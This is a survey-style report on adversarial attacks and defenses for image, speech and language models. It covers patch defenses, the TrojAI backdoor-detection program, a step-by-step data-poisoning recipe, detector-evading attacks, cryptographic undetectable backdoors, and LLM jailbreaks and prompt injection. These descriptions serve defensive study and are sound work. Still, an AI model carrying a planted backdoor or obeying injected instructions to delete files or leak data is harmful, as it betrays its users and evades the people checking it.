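The second step repairs mistakes in the first. If the network misses a corner of a square sticker, the matching square still covers the corner. The researchers proved that this step hides the whole patch as long as the network's errors stay below a set share of the patch's area. They did not prove that the errors will stay that low, and an attacker can design a patch to increase them.

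They prepared for this by training the network on patches designed to fool it, which produced most of the improvement. Under an adaptive attack with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the detector's mean average precision was 18.7 with a network trained only on ordinary patches, 40.5 after the extra training, and 44.0 once the squares were added. This metric runs from 0 to 100 and measures both finding objects and naming them correctly.

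The next table compares the defense with alternatives on 1,000 everyday photographs. In the ordinary attack, the attacker ignores the defense.

| Defense | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Image compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression appears to help only when the attacker doesn't account for it. Segment and Complete loses only a point against an attacker who accounts for it, and it doesn't lower the detector's score on unattacked images. On overhead images, the detector scored 27.2 without an attack. An adversarial patch lowered that score to 5.3 without Segment and Complete and to 22.1 with it.

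These results allow a rough comparison with GARD's targets, using precision in place of accuracy. On the everyday photographs, the defense recovers 86% of the precision lost to the adaptive attack, which is above the Phase 2 target of 70% but below the Phase 3 target of 95%. Its improvement over compression is 1.3 under the ordinary attack, which barely meets DARPA's Phase 1 target, and 8.2 under the adaptive attack, which easily exceeds the Phase 3 target of 3. The result therefore depends on which attack is used on the baseline.

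The defense works less well against fainter patches, which are harder to spot. Its designers tested it against the strongest adaptive attack they could find, but outsiders have often found stronger attacks on other defenses.

Liu and colleagues ran a small physical test, using 138 APRICOT photographs and a detector that the patches had not been designed for. The attacks succeeded in 11 photographs (8.0%) without the defense and 3 (2.2%) with it. The network had trained on the other 873 photographs, which show different patches made by the same method. All of the patches were older than the defense, so none had been designed to get past it.

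### A guarantee against patches

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to rule out a cleverer patch, at least for some images. Their method does not need to recognize the patch. Suppose that an attacker can change a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, in any way and at any position. The defense uses 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels, spaced so that at least one of them hides the patch completely wherever it is. It then works like this:

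1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take an answer that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place and classify the picture again with each of the 36 masks added as a second mask.
3. If all the new answers agree with the answer being checked, return it. If not, discard it and check the next one.
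4. If none of these answers passes, return the most common answer from the first step.

The proof covers pictures that the classifier labels correctly without a patch under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. An attacker who adds a patch to such a picture cannot change the final answer. At least one of the 36 first masks hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the first 36 answers can never all be the same wrong one. If a first mask leaves part of the patch visible and produces a wrong answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right answer, so the wrong answer fails the check. The right answer from a mask that hides the patch always passes.

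A developer only has to run the 666 combinations to certify a labeled test image. The best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defense. It was certified on 62.1% of the photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image, while the best earlier method had reached 26.0%.

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers far larger changes than randomized smoothing's does. Turning a 32-by-32 square from white to black changes the image by an L2 distance of about 55, while the largest radius smoothing could certify on ImageNet was about 3.8. But PatchCleanser offers no guarantee against faint changes spread over the whole picture.

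The developer also has to choose the largest patch to defend against. The guarantee fails if the attacker's patch is bigger, which can happen as the camera approaches a sticker and it takes up more of the picture. Defending against larger patches lowers certified accuracy, to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the picture. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 images, the defense certified 63.2% of them against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

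PatchCleanser runs the classifier many times on each picture, which took 0.67 seconds per picture, too slow for every frame of a video on that hardware. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures. PatchCleanser also assigns one label to each picture, whereas a system looking for vehicles needs an object detector. The National Science Foundation, Army and Navy research offices, and Princeton programs supported the work, and the acknowledgments do not mention GARD.

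### Speech and video

GARD required its teams to work on sound or video as well as images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which GARD helped fund, tested two programs that turn speech into text. The strongest attack added noise that listeners would not notice and made the programs output the attacker's chosen phrase almost perfectly.

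The researchers' best defense passed each recording through a vocoder, which reduces speech to a compact summary and builds a new recording from it, removing much of the attacker's noise. They also trained the speech recognizers on noisy recordings. This lowered the share of words that Espresso, the newer program, got wrong under attack from about 100% to 15.8%. Without an attack, the defended program got 5.2% of words wrong, compared with 4.4% for the undefended one.

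The attacker in that test did not know about the vocoder. The researchers also tested an attacker who did, but only against the older program, DeepSpeech, because the calculations were slow. The defense had lowered DeepSpeech's error rate to 37.2%, and this attacker raised it again, to 97.6%. The attacker still could not make DeepSpeech write the chosen phrase, but could make the transcript useless. All of these results come from digital attacks on 100 recordings.

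Speaker identification may be easier to defend than speech transcription. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021), also funded by GARD, combined a vocoder with random noise and tested the defense against attackers who knew about it. Average accuracy was 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system. The undefended system scored that high partly because it could already resist some of the weaker attacks, so the averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

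Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues at the University of Southern California took a similar approach in *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (2021). They trained a network to clean up speech before transcription and tested it within GARD against a black-box attack. They found that it made the recognizer more robust without making it worse on normal speech. Backdoors in speech systems have received less attention. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, nobody had proposed a dedicated defense against one known method of planting a backdoor in a speech recognizer.

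For video, *MultAV* (2020) introduced an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. It acknowledges the same GARD award as Segment and Complete and the speaker study, so at least one team that built defenses also invented an attack, despite DARPA's original rule against doing so. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) tested a defense against this attack and five others, including one that altered the borders around the frame. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) extended the find-and-remove approach to video by painting over patches with an average color, and reported better protection than earlier methods.

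Both video defenses used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short clips of people doing activities such as sports. Adding a patch to a stored clip does not show whether a printed patch would keep working as the camera moves.

### Several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon combine different types of sensors, since a printed patch that fools a camera should have no effect on radar, but they did not attack a combined system. Their main case study was a fatal accident with no attacker, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding its record of how she had been moving. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

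In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested attacks on five methods of merging camera and radar data to locate objects and estimate distance. They concluded that merging alone does not guarantee robustness. The methods were clearly less robust in some respects than in others. If the software relies mostly on one sensor, an attacker may need to fool only that one. Zhou and Wu suggested estimating how reliable each sensor is at a given moment and checking whether the sensors agree.

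### Do physical attacks work outside controlled tests?

RAND's researchers concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are mostly impractical. In their main test, they attached printed patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they attacked. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the real footage, the patches still caused errors at about 100 feet, such as the Jeep being detected as two objects. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to fool a distant surveillance aircraft.

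They also argued that a patch that works 99% of the time is not good enough. At 30 frames per second, the software would still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. But this assumes that each frame is a separate chance to fail. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

Simpler methods often worked as well as sophisticated attacks, or better. In a test on Mandarin recordings, a speaker-identification system was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack lowered this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a slight reduction in the sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. That attack also failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, but they noted that a newer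 attack had succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air and that audio attacks might be approaching practical use.

The researchers simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images. The detector's precision fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Retraining is a good defense against a known trick, but the defender has to notice the trick first, which is hard when it is meant to hide something.

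DARPA was less reassuring than RAND. According to *SABER*, which describes DARPA's program for attacking battlefield AI under realistic conditions, most tests have taken place in far more controlled settings than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA concluded that the risks "remain largely unknown." It had a reason to stress the uncertainty because it was making the case for a new program, but RAND's evidence doesn't remove that uncertainty.

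The Jeep test used one vehicle and one method of making patches, and two of the three detectors were not designed for desert conditions. One of those two often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The test is good evidence that a printed patch will not hide a vehicle from a high-flying aircraft, but much weaker evidence about a small drone that comes within 100 feet, where the patches had some effect. RAND also left out decoys, which make software detect objects that are not there. APRICOT's patches were decoys, and they worked about half the time when they filled at least a tenth of the picture.

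## Can hidden backdoors in a model be found and removed?

Defenders can often find simple backdoors in small models, but they cannot yet be sure that they have removed one. In some rounds of IARPA's TrojAI program, the best detectors separated clean models from trojaned ones almost perfectly, but in the program's last detection round on language models, they did little better than guessing.

Most of the evidence comes from the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include the people who managed the program, built the detectors and tested them. They had an interest in a good result, but they openly report what failed.

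### How attackers plant a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, and TrojAI's testers made most of their own trojaned models this way. For a model that reads traffic signs, it works like this:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a red polygon, and a wrong answer for the model to give.
2. Paste the polygon onto some training photographs of one sign, and change their labels to the wrong answer.
3. Paste it onto photographs of other signs too, but leave those labels correct.
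4. Train the model as usual on the altered and unaltered photographs.

The model learns to read signs normally and to give the wrong answer only when the polygon is on the chosen sign. Without step 3, it might give that answer for any sign with a polygon, which would be easier to notice.

Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, and even a tester who tried a red polygon might put it on the wrong sign. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only in one part of the image or only in one color. Others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. In one object detector, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect all the others.

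An attacker who has the finished model can insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. One such method, BadEdit, needed only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned versions. In tests on two older language models, its backdoors often had success rates near 100% and barely affected normal performance.

There is little sign yet that attackers are planting backdoors in models. Researchers ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, though the detectors could have missed an attack.

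### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI started work in 2020 with four lead contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a set of models labeled clean or trojaned. Each team used these models to build a detector and sent it to NIST, which ran it without internet access on hidden models. Teams could submit about twice a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. NIST kept a second hidden set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the first.

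The testers built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them trojaned. They ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In 2022, IARPA extended the program to more kinds of models and to removing backdoors. Later rounds included fewer labeled models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, because a real defender would rarely have hundreds of examples.

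The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms when trojaned models are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On TrojAI's test sets, where half the models were trojaned, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. In a public repository where one model in 1,000 was trojaned, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

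### Reading the weights

TrojAI's teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for traces of tampering in the model's weights, without running the model:

1. Collect many models already labeled clean or trojaned.
2. Summarize each layer's weights with numbers such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.
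3. Train a classifier to tell clean from trojaned models by these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

This is usually fast. ICSI's version took about 10 minutes to check all the models in a PDF malware round, but 34 hours in one object detection round.

A simpler check works for triggers that affect every kind of input. It adds up the final-layer weights for each possible answer and uses a standard outlier test to look for an unusually large total. The attacker's answer tends to have one because the model has to give that answer for a much wider range of internal signals than any other.

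Comparing individual weights across models is harder, because the units in a layer can be in any order without changing what the network does. The weight in position 500 of one network may have nothing to do with the weight in position 500 of another. Sorting each layer's weights by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random starting weights.

Models adapted from the same public network mostly keep its weights in the same order, so a defender can subtract the original weights to see what changed. Reese and colleagues acknowledged that this made detection significantly easier. Some of the best scores for weight analysis therefore depend on knowing which model the attacker started from.

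### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the suspect model and tries to work out the trigger. For an image classifier, a defender takes each possible answer t in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for ordinary pictures:

minimize over m and p the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·(size of m).

Here x is a clean picture, f is the model, m is the area the patch covers, and p is the patch's colors. The loss L is small when the model answers t, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. If most answers need a patch that covers a third of the picture and one needs only a small corner, that answer is probably the target of a backdoor.

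Trying every answer takes a lot of computing. A method called K-Arm concentrates on answers whose patches are already small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Scanning object detectors takes even more computing because a picture contains many objects and the trigger may affect any of them. Some existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but the limit in one TrojAI round was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, which drops unpromising objects early in the search, took a few hundred seconds.

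Text poses its own problem because the search cannot move from one word to another in small steps. PICCOLO, a method from the Purdue-led team, treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, so the search can adjust the proportions gradually. It then finds likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it does not need to recover the exact trigger.

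This table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues listed for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they listed none.

| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Positive or negative text | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Several language tasks | – | 0.92 |
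| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
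| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Each column combines several detectors because teams had to adapt a method significantly for each new type of model. The trigger inversion column also includes some related methods. For example, the method for game-playing agents measures how each part of the input affects the agent's choices but does not reconstruct a trigger.

Weight analysis did best on small models and on those adapted from a known original. It did much worse on the varied object detectors, where a simple version scored between 0.51 and 0.56. ICSI also found that its scores fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. One possible cause is that a large network can store a backdoor by spreading the change over many weights, instead of changing a few weights a lot as a small network must. Another is that larger models yield more statistics, so the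 classifier needs more example models to learn which ones matter. Trigger inversion held up better on large models but needed far more computation.

Many of these rounds, especially the early ones, used simple attacks. Some of TrojAI's own contractors developed an adaptive attack called GRASP. It changes how the attacker trains a backdoor so that gradient-based searches for the trigger fail, without making the backdoor less effective.

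### Detectors that learned the round

Detectors often worked well only on the kind of model their designers had prepared for. The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. The Purdue-led team's detectors generalized better with each round, though even its last set did only moderately well on the December models.

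Detectors also overfit the labeled models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Purdue-led team did very well on those models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the labeled models but much better on the hidden ones, and passed the round's target. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so teams do not seem to have gained much by repeatedly adjusting their submissions to the leaderboard.

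The testers then looked at which features of a model made its backdoor hard to detect. Well-known model designs and datasets often made little difference. The learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, which a buyer of a finished model may not know, mattered more.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can develop something like a backdoor by accident. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans.

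Trigger inversion caused many false alarms because it finds any small pattern that reliably changes a model's answer, whether or not an attacker planted it. In object detection, ordinary adversarial patches could fool clean models more than half the time. The triggers that the scanner ODSCAN reconstructed from trojaned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rates alone could not separate clean models from trojaned ones. ODSCAN therefore also used the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

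Another method, Ex-Ray, compares the suspected trigger with real differences between the two classes. Suppose Alex and Brian differ mainly in their noses, and a face-recognition model mistakes Alex for Brian when a patch covers Alex's nose. If the patch affects the same internal signals as swapping their noses would, it is probably exploiting a natural feature. If it affects unrelated signals, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

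The distinction matters most to someone investigating sabotage, because a test that flags both deliberate backdoors and accidental flaws is poor evidence that a supplier did anything wrong. A buyer who wants a safe model has reason to reject or repair a flagged model in either case, and Reese and colleagues noted that some of their detection methods could help find and fix accidental flaws.

The report is inconsistent about how well TrojAI kept detectors from mistaking natural weaknesses for backdoors. One passage describes false alarms as a persistent challenge that the teams only partly overcame, while another states that TrojAI overcame the problem. The more cautious description seems right, because the report lists finding reliable ways to tell the two apart as future research. The testers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that fewer natural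 weaknesses would confuse the detectors. Models from less careful developers could therefore cause more false alarms.

### Why language models were harder

The perfect score for language models in April 2024 came from an easy test with only 12 hidden models. Each trojaned model responded to a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and both appeared so often in its training data that its outputs revealed them. Given the word "mercury," for example, one model would produce the rest of its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer."

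BAIT, the Purdue-led team's method, takes advantage of the fixed replies by searching for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. Once a trojaned model has produced the first word piece of that reply, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each piece in the vocabulary as a possible first one and checks whether the model keeps following it with the same text for many different prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, this takes 32,000 starting points, whereas a brute-force search for a five-piece trigger would have to cover about 3 × 10²² possibilities.

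The testers then changed the backdoor. In one version, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to it. The advertisement varied with the question, so detectors had no single reply to recover. In the October 2024 round, which had 136 hidden models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

Reese and colleagues concluded that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models. The contrast between the two rounds supports this conclusion for backdoors with varied replies. TrojAI did not test frontier models, reasoning models or autonomous agents, so it provides limited evidence about today's systems.

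### Newer scanners for language models

Researchers have since made progress on backdoors with fixed triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for models whose weights are public. It needs no examples of trojaned models and works like this:

1. Prompt the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. This can make a trojaned model repeat pieces of its training data, often including the examples that planted the backdoor.
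2. Look for suspicious strings in that text.
3. Put each string into ordinary prompts and measure the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make its output much more predictable.
4. Rank the strings by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner often does not need the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In some models, a single word piece is enough.

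Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 trojaned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to prove that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

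The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, as in TrojAI's easier language model round. Microsoft had only early results for backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and warned that the scanner could miss other types.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that trojaned models leak their training data, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered a single backdoor and did not evaluate the full scanner, but it suggests that leaked text is less useful when the trigger is a topic or tone rather than a fixed phrase.

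Weight analysis has improved too. In tests on two small language models, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model or using labeled examples. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, its overall ranking no longer put the trigger first. The trigger still ranked first at some place in each model's weights, but a defender would not know which place to trust.

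### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspicious model would be expensive, so TrojAI's later rounds also tested ways to repair them. The score, called fidelity, combines how much of the backdoor a repair removes with how much of the model's ability it preserves:

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

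The Selective Amnesia method does not require the defender to know the trigger. It first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that the model forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labeled examples, which contain nothing that would teach it the backdoor again.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its internal signals as it processes each input. SRI's version compares these signals with those from 300 reference images. In a test on image classifiers, it cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean images. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for simply deleting some of the weights. The test conditions were favorable, because SRI had trained the correction on 288 similar traffic-sign classifiers,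 half of them with known backdoors.

Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, the highest fidelity was 0.52, and attacks on the repaired models still succeeded 66% of the time on average. NIST's own example entry scored 0.45. Another entry reduced attack success to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, no better than guessing.

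A perfect score would not prove that a repaired model is free of backdoors. The testers could measure attack success because they had planted the triggers. A defender with a suspect model does not know its triggers, and the model may have a second backdoor or still respond to a variation of the first trigger. For this reason, Reese and colleagues listed complete removal as an unsolved problem.

Studies of how backdoors work inside language models help explain why they are hard to remove. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. They ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words, once by how much they handled the trigger and once by how much they handled language in general. Between three and six heads were in the top ten of both rankings.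 Deleting the heads that process the trigger could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a similar backdoor and found that many of the internal features that reliably detect the trigger don't control the response. Switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing languages, so finding the features that recognize a trigger doesn't necessarily show a defender which ones to remove. Features in the main stream of information between layers had more effect, and switching some of them off suppressed the backdoor.

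### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to use cryptography to build backdoors that are undetectable in principle. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. The backdoored model checks its input for a hidden valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. A tester without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so running the model on any practical number of inputs will not reveal the backdoor.

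Someone with access to the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The researchers therefore designed a second backdoor, for a family of learning methods that rely on random features. The attacker uses the required training program and data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the finished weights and all the training data cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

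These proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the second covers only certain learning methods. They rule out a detector that works on every possible model, but they do not show that backdoors produced by ordinary poisoning are undetectable, and TrojAI's teams found many of these. The proofs also do not rule out repair, since a defender can retrain a model without first knowing whether it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues gave this as one reason the program turned toward removal.

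### A guarantee against poisoned data

A developer who controls the training can get a guarantee of a different kind, though TrojAI mostly left this case out. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited how much damage any poisoned example can do:

1. Divide the training examples into separate groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
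3. Let the models vote on each new input.

Adding or deleting one training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "stop sign," 60 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. An attacker would have to turn 45 votes from "stop sign" to "speed limit" to force a tie at 105 each. The answer is therefore safe against any 44 additions or deletions, however cleverly the attacker chooses them. (Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in another group.)

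On a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 pictures added to the training set. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, less than 0.02% of the training set. Splitting the data into more groups would force an attacker to change more votes, but each model would learn from fewer examples and make more mistakes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by using each example to train several models.

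A much better defense may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no method trained on N examples can withstand many more than N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models trained on separate groups of examples is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible.

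*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger would not work on models trained on clean data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover natural trojans, whose triggers work without any poisoning.

Attackers may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion word pieces, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. This held even though the largest models saw about 43 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of their data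 was far lower.

Some backdoors are easier to plant than others. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested four attack goals. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data had effects that survived later safety training for every goal except getting the model to comply with harmful requests. Making the model useless on command required poisoning only 0.001% of the data.

To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents couldn't change an answer, a voting defense would need at least 501 separately trained language models, even if they all agreed. Each would learn from only about 0.2% of the data.

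## Did the defenses carry over to large language models?

The attacks on image classifiers carried over to large language models, but most of the defenses did not. In 2025, researchers tested 12 published defenses for language models, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Companies have made their best-protected models much harder to attack, so an expert may need hours to do what used to take minutes. Even so, British government testers have found a way past the defenses of every system they have examined.

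Attackers use two main methods. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explain how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them when it reads the material for the user, who is usually the victim. This is most dangerous with an AI agent that can use tools, because the hidden instructions might get it to delete files or send out private data.

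### What changes when the input is text

Image researchers limit attackers to small changes so that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position* that jailbreaks have no such natural limit. A model should not give out bomb-making instructions whatever the user types, so the attacker can use any text, including nonsense, an invented story, or a request spread over a long conversation. Attackers also don't need to hide their changes, because people rarely check a prompt before it reaches the model.

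Language models are simpler to defend than image classifiers in one respect. An image classifier should output "cat" for cats but not for dogs, whereas a language model should never produce certain outputs. But an attacker can split a harmful request into several questions that each look harmless, so even this rule is hard to define and test.

If anyone can download a language model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model to comply and may not need a clever prompt. Researchers would consider this attack pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can change the weights can obviously make its answers worse. But it is useful to a jailbreaker, because the retrained language model still has the dangerous knowledge.

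Attack success is also harder to measure for language models. A stop sign has one correct label, but a language model can answer a request in countless ways, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Early studies looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without them as a successful attack, even if the response was useless. Researchers now usually have another language model judge the responses, but these judges also make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. If a defense filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a near-perfect score while letting through the harmful responses that the judge also misses. A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so a fair test has to measure usefulness as well.

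Prompt injections are easier to score, because a tester can check whether the agent took an unauthorized action, such as sending an email. But a realistic test needs a working environment with messages, files and tools, which takes a lot of effort to build.

Text also makes it harder for a program to search for attacks. Projected gradient descent can change an image in small steps, such as raising a pixel's red value from 120 to 122, but a word can only be swapped for another word. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but a swap is such a large change that the suggestion is often wrong. Gradients are therefore a much better guide for attacking images, even though text offers fewer options to search. Twenty word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ different strings, far fewer than the number of allowed changes to a single photograph.

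People are good at attacking language models because they can write persuasive sentences, whereas they can't work out by eye which pixels to alter in an image. Rando and colleagues noted that human experts still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. A developer therefore cannot estimate a language model's worst case by running a standard program, as image researchers do with AutoAttack. Many leading models are also closed and change without notice, so an outsider may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

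### From pixels to words

Some of the first automated attacks on language models used images. Certain models accept images as well as text, so an attacker could adjust the pixels with the same gradient methods that fool image classifiers. Attacks through text alone were much weaker. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported tests in which a successful attack was known to exist, but the best automated methods failed to find it. A model that withstood these methods was therefore not necessarily robust. The paper predicted that better text attacks would succeed.

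A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues presented such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program adds a string of text to a harmful request and gradually improves the string. It uses the model's gradient to shortlist changes, then tests them. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. To make it work widely, they optimized it for many requests and several models at once, much as the designer of an adversarial patch averages over many camera angles.

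A string optimized on 25 harmful requests also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and on 84% of those to Llama 2. The researchers then tried strings made on open-weight models against commercial models whose weights they could not see. This table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded, counting a request if any of several strings worked:

| Model | Request alone | Request with added strings |
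|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

These results bear out DARPA's 2019 concern about transfer attacks, but the differences between models are hard to interpret. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which may explain why strings made on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. A separate content filter may have lowered Claude's figures. Human effort also still mattered, since a member of the team got GPT-3.5 to comply with nearly all the requests it had resisted by rewording them, spending at most 30 seconds on each.

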